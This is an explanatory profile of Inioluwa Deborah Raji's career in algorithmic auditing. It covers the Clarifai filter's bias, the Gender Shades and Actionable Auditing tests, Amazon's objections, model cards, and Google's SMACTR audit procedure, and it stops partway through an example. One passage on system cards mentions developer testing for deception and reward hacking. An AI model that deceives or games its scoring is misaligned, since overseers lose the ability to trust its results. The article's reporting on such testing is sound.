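# Inioluwa Deborah Raji: Her Path from Toronto Engineering to Algorithmic Auditing at Berkeley

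## Engineering in Toronto, the Clarifai internship and an outline of her career

Inioluwa Deborah Raji is a Nigerian-Canadian computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. She studies how to test artificial intelligence (AI) systems and hold the companies that make them to account. Her best-known work was on facial analysis, software that infers attributes such as gender from a picture of a face. She and the MIT researcher Joy Buolamwini measured how much worse commercial products performed on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men. Raji later helped design checks for Google's own staff to run, and has since worked on the access, tools and rules that outsiders need to examine AI systems.

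Her career is interesting mostly because she has attempted roughly the same task, checking AI systems, from very different positions. As an intern she found a fault in her employer's product and, by her later account, could not get anyone to fix it. As an outside tester she had little access but could publish what she found. At Google she worked alongside the people who build the products and saw how long it took to change how they worked. Much of the current argument over whether makers or outsiders should check AI systems is about what a checker can do from each of these positions.

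### Training data, benchmarks and audits

Engineers build most modern AI systems by training them. They collect many examples, called training data, and an algorithm adjusts a program until its output fits the right answers for those examples. Nobody writes a rule for what a face looks like, so the program uses whatever patterns separate the examples, including some that its makers never noticed.

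Engineers usually test a program on a benchmark, a fixed set of examples with known answers. The overall score makes products easy to compare, but it doesn't show which groups the errors affect. For example, a hypothetical test set might contain 950 light-skinned faces and 50 dark-skinned ones. A program that is right about 98 per cent of the light-skinned faces (931) and 60 per cent of the dark-skinned ones (30) scores 96.1 per cent overall. MIT Technology Review's *Inioluwa Deborah Raji* (2020) described a similar situation at companies selling face software. They tested their products on pictures as lopsided as the training data, so a system could pass with over 95 per cent accuracy but reach only 60 per cent for minority groups in real use.

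An algorithmic audit is a structured test of an automated system against stated criteria, such as equal accuracy across groups of people. It may well include a benchmark, but Raji thinks it should include much more. In the abstract of a talk she gave at Berkeley in February 2026, published by Bay Area Science as *Beyond the Benchmarking Paradigm*, she proposed adding incident reports, simulations of the workflow around a system, and pilot experiments. In a hospital, for example, one of the settings she studies, a program's score on stored patient records doesn't show whether doctors will act sensibly on its output.

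The same abstract defines AI auditing as the *independent* evaluation of systems already in use. Read strictly, that definition would exclude the checks Raji worked on at Google, which a company's own staff carry out before release. People in the field, including Raji, generally call both "auditing" and add an adjective to distinguish them.

Staff who carry out an internal audit can look at the training data and the code, talk to the engineers, and in principle stop a launch. But they answer to the managers who want the launch to happen, and the company decides whether to share the results outside. Third-party auditors are independent of the company and its clients. They often have only a customer's access, typically through an API, which lets developers send data to a company's system and receive its output. They can show that a product fails for some group, but they can rarely see why and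 cannot order a repair, so they rely on publicity. Raji, who had tried both kinds of audit, told MIT Technology Review in 2020 that external audits could hold companies accountable in ways that internal ones could not.

### Posts and honours

Most of the dates below come from Raji's CV. She doesn't list her early internships at the computer-vision startup Clarifai and the MIT Media Lab there, but she has talked about both in interviews.

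| Dates | Post | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2019 | Bachelor's degree in Engineering Science (robotics) | University of Toronto |
| 2017–2018 | Machine-learning intern | Clarifai |
| Summer 2018 | Intern | MIT Media Lab |
| June 2018–November 2019 | Student researcher, paired with the Ethical AI team | Google |
| June 2019–January 2020 | Research fellow | Partnership on AI |
| October 2019–October 2020 | Technology fellow | AI Now Institute, New York University |
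| October 2020–September 2021 | Harms research fellow | Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation |
| 2021–2025 | Fellow; from 2022 also head of the Open Source Audit Tooling team | Mozilla Foundation |
| 2021–2026 (expected end) | Doctoral student in computer science | University of California, Berkeley |
| From June 2022 | Graduate fellow | Stanford RegLab |
| Current in February 2026 | Academic fellow | Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights |

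The posts overlap, and some published accounts make their sequence look neater than it was. MIT Technology Review reported that she joined Google after her time at the Media Lab, but her CV dates the Google post from June 2018, so the two overlapped that summer. Her CV also dates the Mozilla fellowship from 2021, although *Inioluwa Raji* (2020), an Online News Association profile last edited in December 2020, already gives it as her job. That difference of a few weeks matters little. The last row comes from her personal website, *Inioluwa Deborah Raji*, where she describes the Mozilla fellowship as over and the doctorate as in progress.

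| Year | Honour | Awarding body |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AI Innovation Award, "AI for Good" | VentureBeat |
| 2019 | Best paper award, conference on AI, Ethics and Society | AAAI and ACM, two computing associations |
| 2020 | Innovators Under 35, Visionaries category | MIT Technology Review |
| 2020 | Pioneer Award (Barlow), shared with Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru | Electronic Frontier Foundation |
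| 2020 | Best paper award, workshop on retrospectives and surveys at the NeurIPS conference | Workshop organisers |
| 2021 | 30 Under 30 | Forbes |
| 2023 | 100 Most Influential People in AI | TIME |
| 2023 | AI 100 | Business Insider |
| 2024 | Tech for Humanity Prize | New America |
| 2024 | Rise25 Award | Mozilla Foundation |
| 2024 | Best paper award, conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning | IEEE, an engineering association |

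Raji lists no award later than 2024 on either her CV or her website. Her 2019 and 2020 prizes mostly followed from the face audits. At the 2019 conference, she and Buolamwini presented *Actionable Auditing*, their test of five companies' products. U of T Engineering, the news service of her old faculty, attributed the MIT Technology Review honour to her research on racial and gender bias in "facial recognition". She and Buolamwini had tested facial analysis, whereas facial recognition matches a face to an identity or to another picture of the same person, a distinction the press rarely makes. MIT Technology Review's profile also credited her with work at Google on a documentation framework for machine-learning teams and on internal auditing.

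Raji shared the Electronic Frontier Foundation's award with Gebru and Buolamwini, who were also her co-authors that year on *Saving Face*, a paper about the ethics of auditing facial recognition. By 2023 the emphasis had moved to auditing methods. TIME's *Inioluwa Deborah Raji* presented her as someone who develops them for use both inside and outside companies, and mentioned her search at Mozilla for open-source tools that officials or affected members of the public could use. Buolamwini was on the same TIME list, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Dr. Joy Buolamwini named to TIME's Most Influential People in AI 2023*. Raji's Rise25 Award differs slightly from the rest because Mozilla gave it to her while she held a Mozilla fellowship.

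### Engineering Science at the University of Toronto

Raji comes from Port Harcourt in Nigeria and grew up in Ontario. She planned to become a doctor, and McGill University had accepted her to study neuroscience. Then she visited the University of Toronto, where a professor told her that engineering would let her use physics and mathematics to build things that have a real effect. She told MIT Technology Review that she changed her mind overnight.

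She entered Engineering Science in 2014 and specialised in robotics. The degree took five years because she spent one of them in industry, at Clarifai. In early 2019, U of T Engineering listed her as "Year 4 + PEY", its shorthand for a final-year student who has done a Professional Experience Year, a long work placement between the third and fourth years. She had found the faulty filter and led an audit of some of the largest technology companies before she had a degree, although RE•WORK's *Interview with Deborah Raji Forbes 30 Under 30* put both Clarifai and MIT after graduation.

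She took her first programming class at the university and went on to hackathons, where small teams build working software in a day or a weekend. She liked how quickly an idea could become something usable. But she also told U of T Engineering that she had built things at hackathons that could not detect her own face, and that automatic taps had not responded to her hand. Such anecdotes prove little about any particular product, since bad lighting can also make a face detector fail, but they explain why she was ready to suspect the data when she encountered a related fault at work. She has made the connection herself, saying in 2019 that the subject resonated with her because she is a visible minority.

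While a student, Raji also founded Project Include. U of T Engineering described it as a student-led initiative that trained students to teach computer programming in low-income neighbourhoods of Mississauga and the Greater Toronto Area. RE•WORK, an events company, called it a non-profit that widens access to engineering education in low-income and immigrant communities, and said it worked in neighbourhoods officially designated as needing improvement. Raji was still running it in her last term.

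Her engineering degree shaped how she argues. In 2019, when people excused AI companies because the technology was so new, she asked whether the industry would let someone building a bridge cut corners with the same excuse. Seven years later, in her Berkeley talk, she proposed "engineering responsibility" as one of the foundations for auditing.

### The Clarifai filter

Clarifai's founder, Matt Zeiler, had graduated from the same Toronto programme in 2009. Raji joined the company in 2017, after her third year, and worked on a content-moderation model to help clients catch pictures that were "not safe for work". She noticed that it flagged pictures of people of colour far more often than pictures of white people. TIME adds that these pictures were not explicit, so the model was wrong to flag them.

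The cause was in the training data. A filter of this kind needs many pictures labelled "unsafe" and many labelled "safe". The company used pornography for the unsafe set and stock photos, the generic pictures that agencies sell to advertisers and publishers, for the safe set. The people in the pornography were much more racially diverse than the people in the stock photos. Dark skin therefore appeared more often under the label "unsafe", and the training algorithm, which only adjusts the program to separate the two sets, could not correct for this accident of where the pictures came from.

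Raji has not published error rates for the filter, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose each pile holds 10,000 pictures.

| Invented training data | "Unsafe" (pornography) | "Safe" (stock photos) |
|---|---|---|
| People of colour | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| White people | 6,000 | 9,000 |

People of colour make up 40 per cent of the unsafe set and 10 per cent of the safe one. In this data, seeing a person of colour therefore multiplies the odds that a picture is unsafe by 4, while seeing a white person multiplies them by two-thirds (60 per cent divided by 90 per cent).

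Two harmless beach holiday photos might be identical except for the skin colour of the person in them. If everything else in the picture, the sea, the towel and the swimsuit, favours "safe" by 3 to 1, it multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by one-third. The odds start out even because the piles are the same size. For the person of colour they become 4 × 1/3, or 4 to 3, a probability of 57 per cent. For the white person they become 2/3 × 1/3, or 2 to 9, which is 18 per cent. A filter that flags anything above 50 per cent would block the first photo and pass the second. A photo of a person of colour passes only if the rest of it favours "safe" by more than 4 to 1, while a photo of a white person passes even if the rest of it looks somewhat more like pornography than not.

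Training would push a real neural network towards the same shortcut, even though it does not simply multiply two numbers and Clarifai's filter had no field for skin colour. An ordinary benchmark would probably have missed the fault, because the shortcut improves results on new pictures from the same two sources. In the invented data, a program that looked only at skin colour would sort 13,000 of the 20,000 pictures correctly, or 65 per cent. To find the fault, someone has to collect harmless pictures of different people and count the false alarms for each group, which is in essence an audit.

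Engineers could fix this by adding safe pictures of people of colour until their share was the same in the safe and unsafe sets, so that skin colour no longer predicted the label. This requires finding and paying for more pictures, and Raji says she met resistance to that.

Her accounts of what the company did are hard to reconcile. In early 2019, some months after she had left, she spoke warmly of Clarifai to U of T Engineering. She said the company had "noticed and was very explicit about addressing" bias in machine learning, and according to the article, people there regularly discussed AI and ethics. A year later, MIT Technology Review reported that Raji had discovered the imbalance and told Clarifai about it, but the company had kept using the model. Raji recalled that it was very difficult at the time to get people to do anything. She gave TIME a similar account in 2023, saying that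 when she asked for more diverse data, she was told it was hard enough to get any data at all. Clarifai did not reply to TIME's request for comment.

The two versions may not directly contradict each other. The 2019 article never mentions the filter, and in it Raji praises the company's attitude to bias as a subject. A firm can discuss a problem openly and still ship the product that has it, particularly when the fix costs money. But the first version suggests that Clarifai had noticed the problem and was dealing with it, while the later ones suggest that an intern had noticed it and couldn't get it fixed. The later versions are more specific and agree with each other, which makes them somewhat more credible, but both rely on Raji's memory, and Clarifai's side is missing. The cause of the filter's bias is well explained, but it is not publicly known how long the company kept using the filter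 or whether anyone eventually retrained it.

Raji came to think that Clarifai was not unusual. She examined the mainstream data sets that researchers and companies used to train computer-vision systems and found one demographic imbalance after another, including collections of faces with hardly any dark-skinned people. Police forces were already using face recognition systems with this weakness to help identify suspects. She told MIT Technology Review she was shocked that models affecting millions of people were in use with "no sense of accountability". After failing to get support inside Clarifai, she sent her code and results, unasked, to Buolamwini, the only other researcher she knew of who was working on the problem.

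## Auditing commercial face analysis with Joy Buolamwini at MIT

Raji emailed Buolamwini because of a 2016 TEDx talk in which Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, said that commercial face software could not detect her face unless she wore a white mask. According to MIT Technology Review, Raji saw her as a role model, another Black woman in research who had already described the problem Raji had run into at Clarifai. They soon began working together. Buolamwini was already working on Gender Shades, a test of three companies' products that became her master's thesis and then a paper with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research.

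Raji's exact contribution to Gender Shades is unclear. MIT Technology Review wrote that she compiled the data set and helped run the audits. But the tests took place in April and May 2017, and Raji probably sent her email after that, since the magazine says she sent it a few months into an internship that began after her third year at university. In her thesis, *Gender Shades*, submitted that August, Buolamwini (2017) thanked Raji for "helping with reference verification". The press kit for MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* project credits her with "Data Opps", presumably data operations. The 2018 paper lists Buolamwini and Gebru as its authors, and its acknowledgements name only the dermatologist who checked the skin-type labels.

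Raji may have worked on the data between the thesis and the paper. The set of faces was 44.39 per cent female in the thesis and 44.6 per cent in the paper, so somebody revised it. This evidence suggests that she supported the project, while Buolamwini and Gebru designed the audit and ran the original tests. The study Raji led came a year later.

### The benchmark and the 2017 results

Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. All three companies offered gender classification, a form of facial analysis that labels a face male or female.

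Existing benchmarks contained very few dark-skinned women. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reported that IJB-A, a US government benchmark, was 4.4 per cent darker-skinned women and 59.4 per cent lighter-skinned men.

They therefore built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the countries' populations are near opposite ends of the range of human skin colour. Governments had already put the portraits online under permissive licences. The dermatologist assigned each face a type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. The researchers called types I to III "lighter" and IV to VI "darker". They preferred skin type to race because racial categories change from country to country and cover very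 different complexions.

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 per cent of the new benchmark, or about 270 people. The table gives the percentage of faces in each group that the software assigned to the wrong gender.

| Product, May 2017 | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
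| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Guessing at random would give an error rate of 50 per cent, so misclassifying about a third of darker-skinned women is a very bad result. Skin colour alone doesn't explain these errors, since Face++ did better on darker-skinned men than on any other group. An audit that compared only men with women, or only darker with lighter faces, would have found a smaller gap.

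The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, which could have explained the difference in error rates. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were consistent and the members' skin types varied most. Microsoft's software labelled every man and every lighter-skinned woman there correctly but got 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women wrong. The South African set included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the comparison is rough, but a gap that large is unlikely to come from picture quality. Buolamwini and Gebru also warned that skin colour might not be the direct cause, since darker skin may go together with face shapes or hairstyles that were rare in the companies' training data.

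### Repeating the test in 2018

During her Media Lab internship in the summer of 2018, Raji set out to learn whether Gender Shades had changed anything. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three original products and added two more, from Amazon and from Kairos, a small face-recognition company. They published an expanded version in 2023. Raji told The Varsity, the University of Toronto's student newspaper, that the press naturally focused on the flaw in Amazon's product, but that she thought the main contribution was the account of how to run and present an audit so that companies act on it.

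Raji and Buolamwini first had to get access without breaking the law or a company's terms of service. They used the APIs as a paying developer would, which let them test the model directly instead of an app built on it. They called the method a "carrier puppet" because a real developer in that position would carry the model's errors over to an app's users.

They then calculated an error rate for each group S:

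error(S) = wrong labels in S ÷ faces in S that received a label

The denominator excludes faces that the software failed to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product finds no face in 20 of 270 portraits of darker-skinned women and mislabels 50 of the other 250. Its error rate would be 20 per cent, or about 26 per cent if the missed faces counted as failures. Excluding these faces is reasonable in a test of gender classification, but it leaves out the failure that Buolamwini had described in her talk and can make a product look better than it is.

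The third part of the method was how Buolamwini and Gebru had released the original results. Raji and Buolamwini named it Coordinated Bias Disclosure, after the computer security practice of telling a program's maker privately about a security flaw and allowing time for a repair before publishing. On December 19, 2017, Microsoft, IBM and Megvii received the Gender Shades paper with the company names removed. The names became public on February 9, 2018, in the published paper and a New York Times article. Earlier audits had often kept vendors anonymous or singled out one company. Raji and Buolamwini argued that naming several competitors at once puts more pressure on each, since none wants to be the last to fix its product.

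They also described the audit as independent of the companies, but it was not entirely independent, because Gebru worked for Microsoft's research arm when the paper came out. Microsoft had the lowest error rates, but the scores are easy to check against the portraits, and nobody seems to have attributed Microsoft's lead to her.

Raji and Buolamwini ran the new test on August 21, 2018. The error gap is the difference, in percentage points, between a product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

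| Product | Error gap, May 2017 | Error gap, August 2018 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.52 | about 0.5% |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 | about 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.71 | about 4.4% |
| Kairos | not measured | 22.5 | 6.60% |
| Amazon | not measured | 31.37 | 8.66% |

Amazon's and Kairos's products made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, so their gaps equal their error rates for darker-skinned women. Amazon's product misclassified about 85 of the 270 darker-skinned women. At the three companies from the first audit, the error rate for this group fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall accuracy rose too, so the companies didn't have to make their products worse for anyone else. IBM released a new version first, 66 days after the December notice, but its repair was the least complete. Microsoft took 189 days and Megvii 190.

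IBM had reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women when it tested its new version on its own replica of the benchmark, whereas Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 per cent. IBM had counted only labels with a confidence score of at least 99 per cent, while Raji and Buolamwini accepted whichever label had the higher score.

In an invented example, a product labels 270 women and gets 46 wrong, an error rate of 17 per cent. If only 200 of the labels reach a 99 per cent confidence threshold, and 7 of those are wrong, the same software's error rate falls to 3.5 per cent, but the other 70 women get no usable answer. The threshold also affects groups unequally. In 2017 IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged down to about 0.75 for darker-skinned women, so a strict threshold would have discarded many more of their results. A fair report would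 give both the error rate and the share of each group left without an answer.

### Did the publicity cause the improvement?

Raji and Buolamwini concluded that Gender Shades had motivated the three companies to prioritize the problem. IBM and Microsoft both cited the study when they announced their new versions, which is good evidence that it influenced them. Accuracy also improved most for the group with the highest error rates in the study.

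But the comparison with Amazon and Kairos can't show how large the influence was. Nobody had tested their products on this benchmark in 2017, so they might have improved as fast as the others from a worse start, or not at all. Raji and Buolamwini also didn't choose the two companies at random. They chose Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because its chief executive had publicly responded to Gender Shades, which makes Kairos a poor example of a company unaffected by that audit.

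Companies also update this kind of software often. Kairos announced a new version in October 2018 and Amazon in November, both before *Actionable Auditing* appeared in January 2019. Megvii's case also fits the theory poorly, since it seemed the least responsive of the three companies in public but reduced its error rate for darker-skinned women the most. However, Raji and Buolamwini had read only English-language sources, and Megvii may have said more in Chinese.

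Information about the companies' motives is limited. MIT Technology Review reported that Raji interviewed people at the three firms, but the expanded paper describes a survey of blog posts, press releases and similar written statements. The audit probably sped up the repairs at IBM and Microsoft, but it is unknown how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

The companies may also have improved their results on the benchmark more than they improved their products in general. They did not have the benchmark between the two audits, but the first paper explained how to rebuild it from public websites. Testing the products on a second set of faces would have helped to settle this.

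### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the results almost at once. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at the company's cloud division, called the paper misleading. He wrote that Rekognition's facial analysis and facial recognition use different technology and training data, so errors in guessing gender are not evidence of how accurately the product matches faces. He also objected that the researchers had used an old version and had not stated their confidence threshold, and said that Amazon could not reproduce their results.

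Wood then cited two tests by Amazon. In the first, the latest version classified the gender of 12,000 people, 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and its accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. In the second, Amazon compared pictures from parliamentary websites with a million other faces and found no false matches at 99 per cent confidence.

The think tank ITIF mostly sided with Amazon. Its *Note to Press* criticised newspapers for treating a study of gender classification as if it were about police face matching, and argued that police don't need software to tell them a person's gender. ITIF accepted that some products did worse on darker and female faces but thought that ignoring confidence scores exaggerated the problem.

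In her reply, reported in Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, Buolamwini said that customers often keep using old versions and default settings, and that software can be very confident and wrong. She pointed out that Amazon had said too little about its test pictures for anyone to judge the result. She also thought police could use gender labels to narrow a search. A statement from a Rekognition customer, the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, supported her on thresholds. The office told a reporter: "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." It later explained that it used the results only as leads and left decisions to officers.

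In late March a group of researchers defended the study in an open letter and asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* counted 26 signatories, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division. Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* later put the number at around 45. The signatories argued that facial analysis and facial recognition are related closely enough that bias in one justifies concern about the other. They also noted that IBM and Microsoft had obtained comparable results by following the paper's instructions, and that Amazon had sorted people by ethnicity when the audit was about skin type.

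Amazon was right that a gender-classification score does not measure face matching, but its own matching test was not much better as a guide to police work. Finding no false matches at 99 per cent confidence doesn't show how many true matches the software missed, or what happens in an office that sets no threshold. The test of 12,000 faces is more relevant. With 2,000 people in each group, a gap of 30 points would have been obvious, so either the November version had largely removed it or Amazon's African American faces were easier to classify than the parliamentarians'. Amazon gave no breakdown by skin type to show which.

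Buolamwini took the argument to Congress that May. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), she asked for a moratorium on police adoption of the technology and urged lawmakers not to limit their rules to face recognition. She cited a report that IBM had given New York police tools to search video by skin tone, hair colour and facial hair. This is a reasonable answer to ITIF, because police can use such labels to search hours of footage, even if they may not need software to guess the gender of someone standing in front of them.

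### Privacy, later tests and sales to police

Raji soon wrote about the weaknesses of her own method. For *Saving Face* (2020), she and her co-authors built another benchmark, CelebSET, from pictures of celebrities and tested commercial products on it as a case study. A narrow audit is easier for a company to act on because it identifies a specific fault, but the company may then improve its product only on the audited task and groups, and leave similar faults elsewhere.

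Repairs can also compromise people's privacy. If a product fails on dark-skinned women, the obvious fix is to collect more pictures of them. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019) quoted an IBM representative on the "very fruitful relationship" that followed the first audit and informed a new database of a million faces. IBM had taken the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Their owners had allowed others to reuse them, but could not have known that this would include research on face recognition. This created a problem of consent, partly for the people the audit was supposed to help.

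In December 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published tests of 189 face-recognition algorithms, which made it easier to judge the dispute over whether the findings extended to recognition. In one-to-one matching, a false positive means that the software accepts two different people as the same person. Depending on the algorithm, this happened 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, and African American women often had the highest rates. NIST therefore found unequal performance in the task that Amazon had said was separate, though it did not show that errors in gender classification cause errors in matching. NIST has continued to publish results by sex, age and region of birth. Differences have persisted, though their size varies greatly between algorithms.

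In June 2020, during the protests for racial equality, IBM left the general face-recognition market and closed its API. Amazon paused police use of its face-recognition product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a federal law regulating it. The audits had helped critics make their case for years, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, had cited Gender Shades in letters to federal agencies. But the timing suggests the protests were the immediate cause.

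Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021. IBM's withdrawal was less complete than it sounded, since in 2023 it won a British government contract for a biometrics system that includes face matching for police. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would remove gender and age estimates from its face service. The 2018 scores describe old software, and the public IBM and Microsoft services that Raji tested no longer classify gender.

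## Checks inside companies: Google, the Partnership on AI and AI Now

Raji joined Google as a student researcher in June 2018, the same summer she was retesting face-analysis products at MIT. Google had selected her for a 12-month research mentorship programme and paired her with its Ethical AI team, though her CV lists her there until November 2019, about five months longer than the programme. Margaret Mitchell, a senior research scientist, led her first project. Timnit Gebru, Buolamwini's co-author on Gender Shades, had by then moved from Microsoft to Google. Andrew Smart, also at Google, became Raji's partner on a later project about internal audits.

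Unlike developers of ordinary software, machine-learning engineers at the time had no established ways of recording their decisions, according to MIT Technology Review. Raji had already seen an example of the problem, which she recalled in a 2020 interview on the Radical AI podcast (*Episode 15*). Someone's model for telling hairstyles apart had a single category for all Black hair. Engineers made such choices without writing them down, and the people affected had no way to object.

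### Model cards

A model card is a short document that states what a model is for, how its developer tested it and how it performs for different groups. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page card with every model they release. It cited car safety, where engineers introduced female crash-test dummies only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

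Raji was the eighth of nine authors and the only one with a university address rather than a Google one. MIT Technology Review wrote that the team drew on her experience at Clarifai to make the format easy to follow. The table shows the card's nine sections, with entries from the paper's main example, a program that detects smiles. The card attributes the program to researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, so Raji probably worked on it.

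| Section | What the developer records | Smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Maker, date, version, type, licence, contact | Version 1, 2018; a neural network first trained on face recognition |
| Intended use | Suitable uses and users, and uses to avoid | Finding smiling photos, adding cartoon smiles, describing pictures to blind people; not for detecting emotion |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect results | Age and gender tested; race, skin type, camera and lighting relevant but untested |
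| Metrics | Error rates chosen, and the threshold for a "yes" | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5 |
| Evaluation data | Test data and the reason for choosing it | Part of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The same details, as far as secrecy allows | Another part of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | Results by age, by gender and by both |
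| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, precautions | All the faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps and further tests needed | No data on race or skin type; only two genders |

The program's false discovery rate, the share of its "smiling" labels that were wrong, was much higher for older men than for other groups. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, meaning the program missed more of their real smiles.

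The choice between such figures can determine whether a program appears to work equally well for two groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program misses 10 per cent of smiles and sees a smile on 5 per cent of unsmiling faces in each of two groups of 1,000 people. If 500 people in the first group are smiling, it labels 475 as smiling, 25 of them wrongly, which is a false discovery rate of 5 per cent. If only 300 people in the second group are smiling, it labels 305 as smiling, 35 of them wrongly, which is a rate of 11 per cent. A company that could pick its metric could report either no gap between the groups or a rate about twice as high in the second. Mitchell and colleagues recommended listing all the error rates and explaining which ones the developer had put first.

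"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges the format's main weakness, that a card is only as reliable as the person who fills it in. The paper says cards are unlikely to be standardised enough soon to prevent misleading ones, and suggests third-party audits as one of several complements.

### What companies made of the format

Google rolled out model cards in 2019 and built them into Google Cloud for its clients. MIT Technology Review reported in 2020 that OpenAI and Hugging Face had adopted similar practices. Hugging Face, now a site where developers share models, did the most to popularize the format. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model, so developers have a self-interested reason to write them.

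*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared the contents of ten model cards with published ethical guidelines. All ten covered the quality of the data, training or results, but only six assessed the risks of using the model, and the developers mostly neglected fairness and explainability. Earlier studies had praised half of these cards, so the average card is probably worse.

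In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face. More than 90 per cent described the model's architecture and its evaluation metrics. About 60 per cent mentioned bias and fairness, often superficially. Developers used 97 different headings for information about how to use a model, which makes the cards hard to compare.

The largest companies now often publish "system cards" instead. A chatbot includes filters, instructions and connections to other software as well as a model, and *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) traces the newer format to Meta's argument that risk arises in the whole system. These documents cover dangers that a simpler model, such as a smile detector, would not have been tested for. Mamirov and colleagues found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 reported tests for biological risks, cyberattacks and deception, while Anthropic's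 for Claude 4.5 included studies of reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring) and of the model's welfare.

Error rates for each group of people, the central idea of the 2018 design, have become a minor item. Mamirov and colleagues' scoring system gives fairness and bias tests 3 points out of 100. The original format also made results by subgroup easy to skip because, as *Position* (2026) notes in a comparison of documentation formats, model cards recommend them but don't require them. Part of the change comes from the technology, because a chatbot that writes essays has no single error rate to break down by group, unlike a smile detector, which is right or wrong about each face.

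Estimates of how complete the new documents are depend heavily on the method used. Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI, the maker of Grok, about 80 per cent, while Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, gave it 14 out of 100. Mamirov and colleagues had language models judge whether public documents covered a list of mainly safety topics, whereas Wan and colleagues also asked for specifics about training data, computing power and the model's use after release. The average score in their index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. The two averages are not strictly comparable because Wan and colleagues had changed the questions and added companies, but those changes don't easily explain why the 2025 average is so low.

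Even published test results are usually difficult to check. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5 per cent of model-test combinations lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. When a developer and an outsider both reported the same test, the outsiders gave 16.6 per cent of these settings and the developers gave none. The median benchmark's documentation covered 10.7 per cent of what the paper's own, rather demanding, format requires.

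### An audit before launch

A model card records how a finished model performs, but Raji's next project at Google was about how to examine a product while people were still building it. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for a dedicated internal audit team. Raji and Smart contributed equally, and Mitchell and Gebru were among the seven other authors. MIT Technology Review described it as a Google project, but according to a footnote, Raji did the work as a fellow of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit of which Google is a partner. She held posts at both organisations for several months in 2019.

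The procedure borrows methods from industries where failures can kill people. Aerospace engineers use failure modes and effects analysis to list the ways a design could fail and rank them by likelihood and severity. Medical device makers keep a design history file, a running record of how a product was developed. Raji and colleagues called the work "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical" and considered this a strength, since they thought AI companies moved too fast. They named the framework SMACTR, after its five stages.

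| Stage | Main documents |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements and a statement of the company's principles (product team); ethical review and social impact assessment (auditors) |
| Mapping | List of everyone involved; map of the system and its development; review of existing records; report on interviews with staff |
| Artifact collection | Checklist of required documents (auditors); model cards and datasheets, which describe the training data (ideally the product team) |
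| Testing | Results of attempts to make the system fail; chart ranking the ethical risks |
| Reflection | Final risk analysis; plan for repairs (auditors and engineers together); design history file; summary report (auditors) |

Raji and colleagues illustrated the stages with an invented consultancy, Company X. One of its clients, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., wants photo booths that take the picture when the customer smiles. During scoping, the auditors read the client's request and ask who could suffer. Hardly anyone seems to be at risk, since the worst outcome is an annoyed or excluded customer.

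During mapping, the auditors find out who is responsible for each part of the booth, interview the engineers and start a list of possible failures. The camera might never fire for autistic people who express emotion differently, people from cultures where smiling in formal pictures isn't customary, or customers who want a serious portrait.

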